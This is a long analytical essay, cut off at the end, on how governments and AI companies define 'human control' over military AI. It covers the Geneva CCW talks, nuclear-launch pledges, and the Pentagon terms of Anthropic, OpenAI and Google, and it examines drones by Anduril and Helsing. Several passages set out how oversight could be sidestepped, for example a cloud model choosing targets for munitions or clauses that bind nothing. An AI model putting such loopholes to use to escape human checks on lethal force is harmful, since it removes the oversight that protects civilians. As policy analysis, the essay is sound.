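In a December 2024 comment to the UN on military AI, Russia opposed putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the phrase has no clear definition in international law. It rejected "context-appropriate human control and judgement", "forms and degree of human involvement", and "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability" for the same reason. But it called human control "an important constraint" on weapons with AI, offered several ways to exercise it, and accepted that the person who decides to use force bears the responsibility. An unofficial translation of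 the comment appears in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

Russia is right that the law has no definition. No treaty contains one, and the scholars and campaigners who have proposed definitions disagree. But treaties often define terms that are new to the law, and the drafters in Geneva were trying to do that.

The laws of war that Russia considers sufficient also depend on words that are open to interpretation. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive" compared with the military gain, and commanders must take "feasible" precautions. Russia could answer that armies and courts have had decades to settle what those two words mean, but not "meaningful" or the Pentagon's "appropriate". That is a fair reason to draft carefully, but Russia's alternative, plain "human control", is no better defined than the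 same phrase with an adjective, and it leaves each army to decide what counts as control.

### The talks in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and other weapons through separate protocols. A 1995 protocol banned blinding laser weapons before they became part of warfare, and campaigners hoped the convention could do the same for autonomous weapons. Informal meetings began in 2014. A Group of Governmental Experts, made up mostly of diplomats with military and legal advisers, took over in 2017.

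The CCW's members decide by consensus, so a single state can block any decision. In November 2023 they asked the group to formulate "elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026, but left open whether that instrument would be binding. The group produced a draft that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others.

Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer at Human Rights Watch, described the central provisions in a statement to the group on September 1, 2026, which is part of Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Paragraph 36 of the draft sets out what human control and judgment involve:

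- a "responsible chain of command" oversees the weapon, so that a human can assess whether its use is lawful and ethical;
- operators limit the scale of its use, the types of target, the time, the area and the number of engagements;
- only a human can change its targets and the parameters of its mission;
- someone or something can deactivate or neutralize it.

This is the closest governments have come to a shared definition, and much of it is concrete. An inspector could check whether a weapon has a limit on the number of engagements and whether its software can alter its own mission. The desert drone would meet the second and third requirements, but it would meet the fourth only if a timer counts as a way to deactivate it. A lawyer could use the same ambiguity in the Pentagon's ethical principles.

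The list is weaker on what a person must know. It calls for a human who can assess whether an attack is legal, but Docherty's summary mentions no minimum amount of information or time. A supervisor with six seconds per target might meet this requirement if she belonged to a responsible chain of command.

Much of the September session concerned single words. Human Rights Watch regarded most of the chair's proposed revisions as fine-tuning, but it wanted the word "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control". If the text required "human judgment" but only "control", a state could argue that an onboard program that keeps a drone inside a set area supplies the control. Human Rights Watch also welcomed a reference in paragraph 35 to "applicable international law, in particular IHL". IHL, or international humanitarian law, is the formal name for the laws of war. The words "in particular" leave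 room for other law, including human rights law, which also governs what police may do in peacetime.

Human Rights Watch also asked states to keep the requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, four words that Russia had singled out in 2024 as undefined. An engineer can test whether a weapon behaves predictably and whether its records allow someone to trace a decision, so deleting the requirements would remove some of the most testable language in the draft.

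Docherty urged governments to adopt the current text or a stronger one, even though it lacked the ban her organization wants on autonomous weapons that target people. She said that ban and explicit references to human rights law could "wait for negotiations". Even the campaigners were prepared to accept a weaker text to get formal negotiations started.

The CCW's five-yearly review conference, held in Geneva in the week of November 16, did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The push for a binding protocol came mainly from Brazil, Mexico, Panama, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary norms.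 Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers the technology.

Because the conference's 128 members decide by consensus, that was enough to stop a treaty mandate. On November 21, the conference instead told the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide only after the drafting whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

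Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted. Ziegler's (2026) title, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, is probably a more accurate description than Thöni's. The group's task in 2023 was to write the elements of an instrument, and in 2026 it became to write the instrument itself. Any treaty would first need a full draft, but the dispute over whether the instrument will be legally binding is no closer to being resolved than it was in 2023.

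### Declarations that bind nobody

Governments that could not agree on a treaty have signed voluntary declarations instead. The United States launched the most detailed one, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. More than fifty states have endorsed it, including Britain, Israel and Ukraine, but China, Russia and India have not.

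The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers all military AI, including decision-support systems, which the Geneva talks mostly leave out. Endorsing states agree to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, to have staff take "appropriate care" and to train people well enough to reduce the risk of automation bias. They also agree to test their systems and build in safeguards against unintended behavior, such as a way to switch a system off. Much of this resembles Directive 3000.09, which also prohibits no weapon.

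The training commitment may be the most useful part because it addresses the problem of a supervisor of ten drones who approves whatever the screen shows. But a state could keep that commitment in good faith and still give the supervisor only six seconds to decide.

A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in February 2023. About sixty governments, including the United States and China, backed a short "call to action" there. Israel attended but did not sign, and the hosts had not invited Russia. The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a fuller "Blueprint for Action". The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it, but China did not.

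At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, the document contained twenty principles. They affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and, where security allows, sharing information about national oversight. Only 35 of the 85 governments present signed. The signers included Britain, France, Germany, Canada, South Korea and Ukraine, but the United States and China declined.

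None of these principles would have forced either country to give up a weapon. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defense minister, described the situation in A Coruña as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but each fears restricting itself while its adversaries do not. This fear explains the resistance to a treaty better than it explains a refusal to sign twenty voluntary principles. The change of government also matters, at least for the United States. The Biden administration had backed both earlier summits, while the Trump administration has shown little interest in multilateral rules for AI.

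### Nuclear launch

Nuclear weapons are the exception. According to the Arms Control Association, all five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes as nuclear powers have affirmed human control over these weapons, especially over decisions to use them. India and Pakistan have made similar statements. The association does not list Israel or North Korea, the other two states with nuclear weapons.

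The wordings differ in how much of the process they cover.

| Statement | What has to stay human |
|---|---|
| British defense AI strategy, June 2022 | "Human political control" of British nuclear weapons |
| Joint American, British and French paper, August 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |
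| US defense act for fiscal 2025 | "Positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decision |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "Ultimate responsibility", and control of "all relevant weapons systems" |
| India, February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
| US report to the NPT conference, 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use, "in all cases" |
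| Russian report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" |

The Biden–Xi wording covers only the president's decision. Suppose a satellite detects heat that might come from missile launches, software labels it an attack, and a president has ten minutes to respond. Machines could do everything up to the president's briefing, and both countries would still have kept their word as long as the president decides. The law for fiscal 2025 covers the next step, but it says only that AI "should not compromise" the principle that a person must act to carry out the decision.

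The joint American, British and French wording also requires a person to take part in the earlier steps that inform the president. That kind of involvement may have mattered a great deal in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. He had reason to doubt the report because the system was new, it showed only a handful of missiles where he would have expected hundreds, and ground radar, a separate source of information, had confirmed nothing. The term "in the loop" would also have covered an officer who merely passed the warning along.

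Russia's wording, a "decisive role" for human judgment, is looser than the American wording. It does not necessarily require a person at every step, and it might allow Perimeter, a Soviet-built system that can reportedly transmit launch orders if an attack has killed the leadership. France's 2026 report to the NPT conference simply referred back to the joint commitment of 2022. China's white paper is about weapons in general, so applying it to nuclear launch is an inference, though a straightforward one.

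China's most direct commitment therefore remains the Biden–Xi statement, made in Lima on November 16, 2024. *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt) quotes the White House version, in which both presidents agreed that people must keep control of "the decision to use nuclear weapons". GZERO Media reported that China had until then resisted a public declaration. China had also shown little willingness for months to discuss nuclear arms at all. The Lima promise is narrower than the one about "informing and executing" in the Seoul blueprint, which China had declined to endorse two months earlier.

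These promises are firmer than the others mainly because governments give up so little by making them. Nuclear powers have few launch systems and strong reasons to keep them under central command, and no president wants a machine to start a nuclear war on its own. The Trump administration did not sign in A Coruña, but three months later it repeated the nuclear pledge and added "in all cases".

But nobody has turned the principle into rules. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear powers about how to apply or enforce the pledge. In May, before a Trump–Xi meeting, the South China Morning Post had reported that the United States and China might move toward discussing the 2024 understanding in more detail. In September, the two governments agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence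 Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, 2026, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had reached an agreement on military AI and called it one of the trip's major achievements.

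Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying first that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

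The first promise covers every military decision, even a drone's choice of which truck to strike, and would rule out the autonomous weapons that both countries are developing. The other two cover only "major" actions. A nuclear launch or an invasion is surely major, but the strike at the Zaporizhzhia gas station, which killed three people, almost certainly is not. The narrower version is the safer reading because Bessent used it twice.

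Even that version covers more than the 2024 statement, because it extends to conventional war, but its wording is weaker. Biden and Xi promised human *control* over a *decision*, while Bessent said that a human would be *involved* in a *launch*. A general who orders a drone offensive is involved in its launch, even if no human controls what the drones do afterwards.

China's published account contains no such agreement. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's own proposal and does not mention weapons, military decisions or nuclear launch. It does report an agreement on an action plan for relations between the two countries, so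 the omission is probably not a matter of style.

Bessent's account may still be accurate, because leaders can reach an understanding in private that one side prefers not to publish, and Xi's sentence is compatible with what Bessent described. But China can't break a promise it has not publicly made. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Neither has said which actions count as major, what the human has to do, or how one country would find out that the other had broken its word.

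On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promising a dialogue on nuclear risks (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, note that it gave no time frame for the dialogue. The four-point declaration does not mention AI, although all three governments had separately endorsed human control of nuclear weapons by then.

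### Is the vagueness a failure or the price of agreement?

One argument for vague wording is that it keeps the states with the most advanced weapons in the talks. Those states are among the most reluctant to accept limits, and under a consensus rule a text can be only as strict as its most reluctant member will accept. China, for example, rejected the longer wording on nuclear launch in Seoul but accepted the shorter version in Lima. Defenders of vagueness can also point out that "excessive" and "feasible" were just as open when diplomats wrote them into the laws of war in 1977, and that later practice made their meaning clearer. A precise definition of an autonomous weapon might also become outdated, or be as narrow as China's and make everything outside it look permitted.

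Critics reply that precise language already exists. The ICRC's recommendations and paragraph 36 of the Geneva draft specify time limits, areas, types of target and numbers of engagements. Critics argue that if governments can agree on a term only while it stays undefined, they still disagree about what it means, and longer talks give armies more time to field the weapons. Russia first used the V2U in combat while the expert group was still drafting.

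States can also make a treaty without waiting for consensus. When consensus talks under the same convention produced only weak rules on landmines in 1996, a group of states led by Canada negotiated a complete ban elsewhere and opened it for signature the next year. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. States could take a similar route for autonomous weapons through the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on these weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed.

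The landmine treaty is a partly encouraging precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons. Many countries destroyed their stockpiles, and the treaty influenced even some states that never joined. But in 2025 Poland, Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania moved to leave it because they wanted mines for defense against Russia, which had never joined. Governments that feel threatened might also leave a ban on autonomous weapons, especially if jamming makes remotely controlled drones useless.

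Vague wording has achieved the most where governments already wanted the same result. On nuclear launch, it let rivals publicly state a shared interest, and officials could now add detail if they chose to. On conventional weapons, governments disagree. Russia and the United States don't want binding limits on autonomous weapons, while the seven states that led the push in November do, so a looser phrase can get all of them to sign without changing what any of them builds. The critics have the stronger argument there, and a treaty among willing states, with limits as specific as those in paragraph 36, would at least bind the states that joined it.

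## What have companies promised about AI in weapons?

Governments have left "human control" largely undefined, and the companies that sell them AI have written limits of their own. Most of the important texts date from 2026. Early that year, the Pentagon told AI suppliers that it would contract only with companies that accept "any lawful use" of their models, with no further limits from the supplier. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publicly refused on February 26. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced a deal on February 28, and Google signed one in April. All three companies say they object to AI in autonomous weapons, but their wordings differ greatly in how much they allow the Pentagon to do.

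### Anthropic's "proper oversight"

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), defined fully autonomous weapons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* as ones that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and choose and attack targets automatically. He said Anthropic would not supply its models for these weapons because the most advanced AI systems are not yet reliable enough and because, "without proper oversight", such weapons can't match the critical judgment of trained troops.

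Neither reason is an objection in principle. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept. He called partly autonomous weapons, "like those used today in Ukraine", vital to the defense of democracy.

The word "entirely" makes Anthropic's limit narrow. If a supervisor can stop a weapon, humans are not entirely out of the loop, so the limit seems to allow weapons with a human on the loop. It would certainly allow the ten drones whose supervisor approves a strike every six seconds.

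"Proper oversight" is harder to interpret, because it is unclear how anyone could oversee a weapon that takes humans out of the loop. Amodei may have meant testing before launch, limits on where the weapon can fly, or a review of its strikes afterwards. He didn't specify, and he didn't say how low the error rate must be for a weapon to count as reliable, so in practice Anthropic would decide when the technology was ready.

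Anthropic's limit has one clear advantage over those of its competitors, which is that it doesn't refer to government policy, so a new version of Directive 3000.09 would not loosen it. But Anthropic can still loosen the limit itself. Opinio Juris' *(Ir-)Responsible by Design* (2026) notes that shortly before the refusal, the company had softened parts of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing the risks of its models.

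When Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's retaliation, four human rights groups filed a brief supporting neither side. According to Abolitionist Law Center's *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026), they argued that the limit Anthropic set on the use of its AI in weapons doesn't address the danger to civilians from semi-autonomous uses.

Claude was already being used this way. The Pentagon plans attacks with the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines intelligence and recommends targets. According to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*, Claude puts intelligence reports into plain language for officers and analysts, and an officer reviews the system's recommendations and either authorizes a strike or passes it to a superior for approval. This satisfies Anthropic's limit, but the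 groups have a point, because a badly summarized report can lead to a strike on the wrong building even if an officer signs every order.

### OpenAI's summary and OpenAI's contract

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines". The one on weapons reads "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" and includes no exceptions.

The contract clause behind this red line, which OpenAI also published, is much narrower. It bars using the AI to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

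The word "independently" might allow a model to direct autonomous weapons while somebody watches. The second condition matters more because it limits the ban to what another rule already prohibits, and very few rules require human control of weapons. In a July letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 calls for human judgment, not control, and permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews. The clearest American requirement for human action applies to nuclear launches.

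A Pentagon lawyer could therefore argue that the clause forbids almost nothing else. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the directive's rules on training, clear controls and off switches together require human control, and that courts are reluctant to read a clause in a way that gives it no effect. However, the contract's next sentence helps the Pentagon, because it requires rigorous testing for any use of AI in "autonomous and semi-autonomous systems". That requirement would be odd if the military could not use OpenAI's models in autonomous systems at all.

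The Pentagon also writes the policy that determines when the clause applies. OpenAI can terminate the contract if the Pentagon violates it, but the Pentagon can't violate the clause in situations where its own policy means the clause doesn't apply.

OpenAI says later policy changes would not affect the contract because it refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today". The published wording only partly supports this. The sentence on testing cites the directive by its date, January 25, 2023, but the phrase "law, regulation, or Department policy" has no date. The missing date became important in June, when President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive. Even if OpenAI is right, the version of the directive preserved in the contract permits autonomous weapons.

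On March 2, OpenAI announced additional contract language on surveillance but did not change the weapons clause. Its head of robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned soon after the deal. PC Gamer's *Microsoft shows support for Anthropic's legal case* quotes her as saying that "lethal autonomy without human authorization" was among the lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got".

### Does keeping the model in the cloud close the gap?

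Besides the clause, OpenAI relies on a contract restriction that keeps its models in the cloud, on remote servers, and off "edge devices" such as the computer inside a drone. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon "would require edge deployment", so its models could not power one. The company also keeps control of its safety stack (the filters, classifiers and model training that limit what its AI will do) and assigns engineers and researchers with security clearances to the project.

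The argument is sound for one kind of weapon, a drone that steers itself into a moving target. A drone diving at a moving truck has to correct its course many times a second, and it can't wait for a distant server or depend on a radio link that the enemy is jamming. A cloud model would be useless to the Molniya drone that struck Zaporizhzhia or to the desert drone without a radio.

Choosing a target requires much less. Suppose a reconnaissance drone streams video to a data center, where a model labels the vehicles and picks one. Another program sends that vehicle's coordinates to a loitering munition, which flies there using its own simple guidance. Nobody has to approve anything after the mission starts, and the model runs only in the data center. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't depend on where the computer is.

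Most of this chain already exists. In *Special Report*, written for the defense publication Janes, Rozouvan recounts an example a Palantir representative gave in May 2026. The company's software sent a message over Link 16, a military data network, directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm the attack by releasing the missile. That pilot is in the loop, but if an air force replaced the pilot with a drone set to fire on receipt, the remote software would do the same work. The war with Iran also showed how much targeting can happen far from the weapon. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), senior American officials said the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

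OpenAI would still have its safety stack, which can refuse requests that its classifiers recognize as forbidden. That is an advantage over a company that hands its model to the customer. But a request to find the armored vehicles in a video looks the same whether the answer goes to an officer or straight to a munition, so OpenAI couldn't tell the difference without knowing what happens after its model answers.

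OpenAI's cleared staff might know. The company describes them as "in the loop", but not in the military sense. They help the government use the system and help improve its safeguards, but the published terms don't give them a role in approving strikes.

The cloud-only rule also covers only the models in the contract. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models that anyone can download, and the smaller one can run on a laptop. The red line against any use of "OpenAI technology" presumably covers them too, but OpenAI cannot see who puts them in a drone.

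### Google's "should not"

Google has not published its Pentagon contract, but journalists have reported some of the wording. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* has the fullest quotation, which says the AI "should not be used for" autonomous weapons, "including target selection", without "appropriate human oversight and control". The same sentence covers domestic mass surveillance.

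Google's wording covers a broader subject than OpenAI's clause. "Including target selection" could cover software that picks targets for a person to approve, which Directive 3000.09 mostly leaves out. Google's wording also specifies control as well as oversight, and it applies whether or not another rule requires a human.

OpenAI's clause says "will not be used", while Google's says "should not be used". Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, says Google's wording carries no legal weight, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. It means that such a use would be unwelcome but would not breach the contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, adds that "appropriate human oversight" need not involve a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire.

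The contract lets the Pentagon decide what oversight is appropriate. It gives Google no "right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", and The Decoder reports that Google agreed to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. If the Pentagon lowered its standard, the clause would give Google no fixed standard to hold it to. Google would also have trouble finding out. The Next Web notes that the company can't see the queries or answers on classified networks that are cut off from the internet.

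A Google spokesperson gave a shorter public version in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, saying that AI should not be used for "autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight". This omits "control" and "target selection", so it is weaker than Google's contract language, whereas OpenAI's public statement is stronger than its contract language. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the wording of Google's contract "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

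The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" to define adequate oversight, Axios reports, because an operator without at least a few seconds to think may become a rubber stamp. The supervisor of the ten drones would seem to meet that standard, with six seconds per target.

Google has sometimes been stricter in practice than in its contract. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest for technology that lets commanders direct drone swarms by voice. Google officially said it lacked the resources, but The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google will sell a general-purpose model to a customer who might use it to build a weapon's controls, but it apparently prefers not to build those controls itself.

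### What the other AI companies have said

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle, the start-up Reflection, and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. Warren complained that the Pentagon had disclosed little about the terms except that they allow "lawful operational use". She asked for the full contracts by July 20. She also asked whether all eight had the same terms, whether OpenAI's had changed since February, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of these companies narrower language that it had not offered Anthropic.

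Microsoft, which sells products that contain Anthropic's models, has stated a position. In March it filed a brief supporting Anthropic's request to suspend the Pentagon's sanctions. Microsoft (2026) wrote that AI should not put the country in a position where "autonomous machines could independently start a war". The company gave this only as an example, so it may object to other uses. Taken literally, though, the sentence permits any autonomous weapon once a war has begun. Seven weeks later Microsoft was among the eight companies, and it is not known whether its contract contains even this limit.

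Musk signed a public pledge in 2018 never to take part in or support the making or use of lethal autonomous weapons. His company xAI nevertheless accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work in February 2026, before OpenAI did. It does not appear to have published any limit on weapons in connection with the deal. Amazon does not appear to have published one either.

Meta was not among the eight. It released its Llama models for anyone to download, under terms that prohibited military use, but in November 2024 it made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. Reflection also plans to make open models, as DW notes, though it had not publicly released any when Warren wrote. Companies can't make OpenAI's cloud-only argument about models like these, because a customer who has the model can install it on any hardware that can run it.

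*When algorithms go to war* (2026), by PAX and Privacy International, profiles most of these companies and concludes that companies "have abandoned their own ethical and legal red lines". Both groups campaign for binding rules on military AI. The charge fits Google, which dropped its earlier principles against weapons work, better than Amazon, which seems to have had no comparable red line.

### Palantir: the customer decides

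Companies that build weapons and targeting systems talk about human control more readily than AI labs do, perhaps because their customers want to hear it. How their products behave when a radio link fails also shows what they mean by human control.

Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir in Britain and Europe, defended Maven in a BBC interview that MyJoyOnline reprinted. He said "there's always a human in the loop" who makes the ultimate decision, then added, "That's the current set-up." When the BBC asked about commanders under time pressure who might have their officers rubber-stamp the output, Mosley said it was "not our role" to decide who gets to make which decision, and that this was up to military customers.

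So "always" describes how customers use Maven today. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's British defense work, told Janes that a human remains in the loop but the system can adapt, within the law, "to the extent that it [the military] wants to automate targeting". Rozouvan describes trials in which a soldier approved a target and passed it on with a phone or tablet.

Maven mostly runs at headquarters, so a lost link would leave a weapon without new instructions. But Palantir has also developed an agent called MAGE for use with drones. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO* (2026) quotes the company's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, on a live-fire exercise in which people stated the mission's purpose and the system did "fully onboard planning" as events unfolded. Onboard planning could continue without a link. The investment site calls this "autonomous battlefield execution", which goes further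 than Sankar, who did not say whether a person approved each shot.

### Anduril: four decisions, then no recall

Anduril's Bolt-M is a small exploding drone that a soldier can carry. According to the company's press release, reproduced in ASDNews' *Anduril Unveils Bolt & Bolt-M* (2024), the operator decides "where to look, what to follow, how to engage, and when to strike". This clearly puts a human in the loop, and it is one of the better company statements on human control because it specifies what the human does.

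The operator of Anduril's Bolt-M drone draws a box around something on the screen, and the drone follows it. Once the operator orders a strike, the drone's software can "maintain terminal guidance even if connectivity is lost with the operator", according to *Anduril Unveils Bolt & Bolt-M Drones*. Armies want this because diving drones often lose their signal to hills, buildings and the jammers that many vehicles carry, according to The War Zone's *Bolt-M Aims To Make Kamikaze Drone Attacks More User Friendly, Effective*.

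The drone is then carrying out a person's decision about a particular object, so Anduril's statement holds up. But the operator can no longer reverse that decision. If the truck in the box turns out to be an ambulance, or stops beside a school bus, nobody can call the drone back. An ordinary artillery shell can't be called back either, although it doesn't follow a moving target.

Anduril also makes Lattice, software that lets one operator direct a team of uncrewed aircraft. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* (2026) calls it a "human-on-the-loop" system but says that the AI only proposes actions and does not authorize lethal force by itself. If a person must approve each attack, the system has a human *in* the loop, and an aircraft that loses its link should not fire.

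Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, thinks elected governments should settle such questions. *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026) quotes him as wanting the decision to stay "in the hands of the people". Luckey has also said there is no moral high ground in using inferior technology, which TechRadar interprets in *Quote of the day by Anduril CEO Palmer Luckey* as a challenge to the idea that humans must always be in the loop. On that view, the four decisions are a Bolt-M feature that a customer could ask Anduril to change.

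### Helsing and the missing signal

The German company Helsing makes the HX-2, a 12-kilogram strike drone with a range of up to 100 kilometers. Germany ordered 6,000 of them for Ukraine, according to Navy Leaders' *Helsing Launches HX-2 Strike Drone From Littoral Boat For First Time*.

Helsing promises on its product page, *HX-2*, that a "human operator stays in or on the loop for all critical decisions." The preceding sentence advertises the drone's ability to "search for, re-identify and engage targets even without a signal". These promises are hard to reconcile, because an operator on the loop cannot stop the weapon without a signal.

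The best way to reconcile them depends on the prefix "re-". If an operator chooses a tank while the link works, and the drone later finds that same tank by itself, a person has still made the critical decision. The HX-2 would then work much like the Bolt-M, with a longer gap between the decision and the explosion. But Janes, drawing on information from the company, describes a drone that could "search for, identify, and engage targets" after losing contact with its operator. A drone that can identify targets, rather than only re-identify them, might choose a tank that no person has seen, which would make it an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

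Other descriptions of the HX-2 differ on the human's role. UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status* reports that Helsing regards the HX-2 as a weapon with an operator "on the loop", while Navy Leaders reports that a human is in the loop for every strike decision. The most informative account, Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK*, reports that the drone can already detect and classify targets by itself. Helsing could technically let it decide to attack too, but leaves that decision to people "for ethical reasons". If so, Helsing could remove people from that decision with a software update. Helsing says that its internal processes let all staff challenge its ethical decisions, but outsiders have no such role.

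The HX-2 may have performed worse in Ukraine than any of these descriptions suggest. In January 2026, RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's military rejects German Helsing drones over critical flaw* relayed a Bloomberg report that jamming had repeatedly cut the drones' links to their operators and that some of the promised AI components were missing. If Bloomberg was right, some HX-2s needed a human operator because they lacked the software that could have replaced one. Helsing told The Defense Post that the report's main source was "unapproved and unverified", and that Ukraine had ordered more than 1,000 of the drones.

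Rheinmetall, a larger German arms maker, describes a stricter arrangement for its FV-014 drone, which the German army ordered in April 2026. The operator stays involved at all times and can abort the mission if conditions change, according to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design IV* (2026). The operator can abort only while the link works, so to keep this promise the drone would have to break off when it lost contact. *Compliance by Design IV* mentions automatic aborts as a possible safeguard but does not specify whether the FV-014 has them. It also warns that the law is unclear on who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon failed: the commander, the operator who lost the connection, or the company whose software mistook a civilian for a target.

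### The promises side by side

The last column of the table gives the person or body that each text names to decide whether a use complies, though most texts name nobody.

| Speaker | Date | Exact words | Loop category implied | Named judge of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, statement by Amodei | February 26, 2026 | Refuses weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely" | In or on the loop | None; in practice Anthropic |
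| OpenAI, summary | February 28, 2026 | "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" | In the loop | OpenAI, which says it can "independently verify" |
| OpenAI, contract | February 28, 2026 | No independent direction "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Whatever law and Pentagon policy require | None; the Pentagon writes the policy |
| Google, contract quoted by The Next Web | April 2026 | "autonomous weapons (including target selection) without appropriate human oversight and control" | Unclear | None; Google has no veto |
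| Google, spokesperson quoted by Axios | April 2026 | "autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight" | Unclear | None |
| Microsoft | March 10, 2026 | No "autonomous machines" that "could independently start a war" | None once a war has begun | None |
| The Pentagon, on its eight deals, quoted by Warren | May 1, 2026 | "lawful operational use" | None | None |
| Palantir, quoted by MyJoyOnline | Spring 2026 | "There's always a human in the loop" | In the loop, for now | The military customer |
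| Anduril, on the Bolt-M, in ASDNews | October 10, 2024 | The operator decides "when to strike" | In the loop until the order to strike | None |
| Helsing, on the HX-2 | Undated | "in or on the loop for all critical decisions" | In or on the loop; unclear without a signal | None |

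## What does human oversight mean in surveillance?

Google's Pentagon contract deals with autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance in a single sentence, and seems to set the same condition for both: "appropriate human oversight and control". The condition suits weapons better, because a person who has to approve a strike can prevent the harm before it happens, while surveillance affects people well before anyone is asked to approve anything.

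Suppose cameras in a railway station compare every passing face with a list of wanted people, and an officer checks each match before anyone makes an arrest. A careful officer will prevent the arrest of a commuter whom the software mistook for a fugitive. But the check doesn't protect the other 100,000 people who walked past that day from being scanned, because the scanning happens before the officer sees anything.

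Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued in 2005 that a computer sifting through data can't invade anyone's privacy because it isn't a sentient being. On that view, the intrusion starts when a person reads the results, so adding human reviewers would make surveillance more intrusive. The argument was stronger when computers mostly searched for keywords. A language model can now read years of someone's messages and summarize them for any official who asks.

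### Authorization, match review and audit

People can oversee surveillance at three points:

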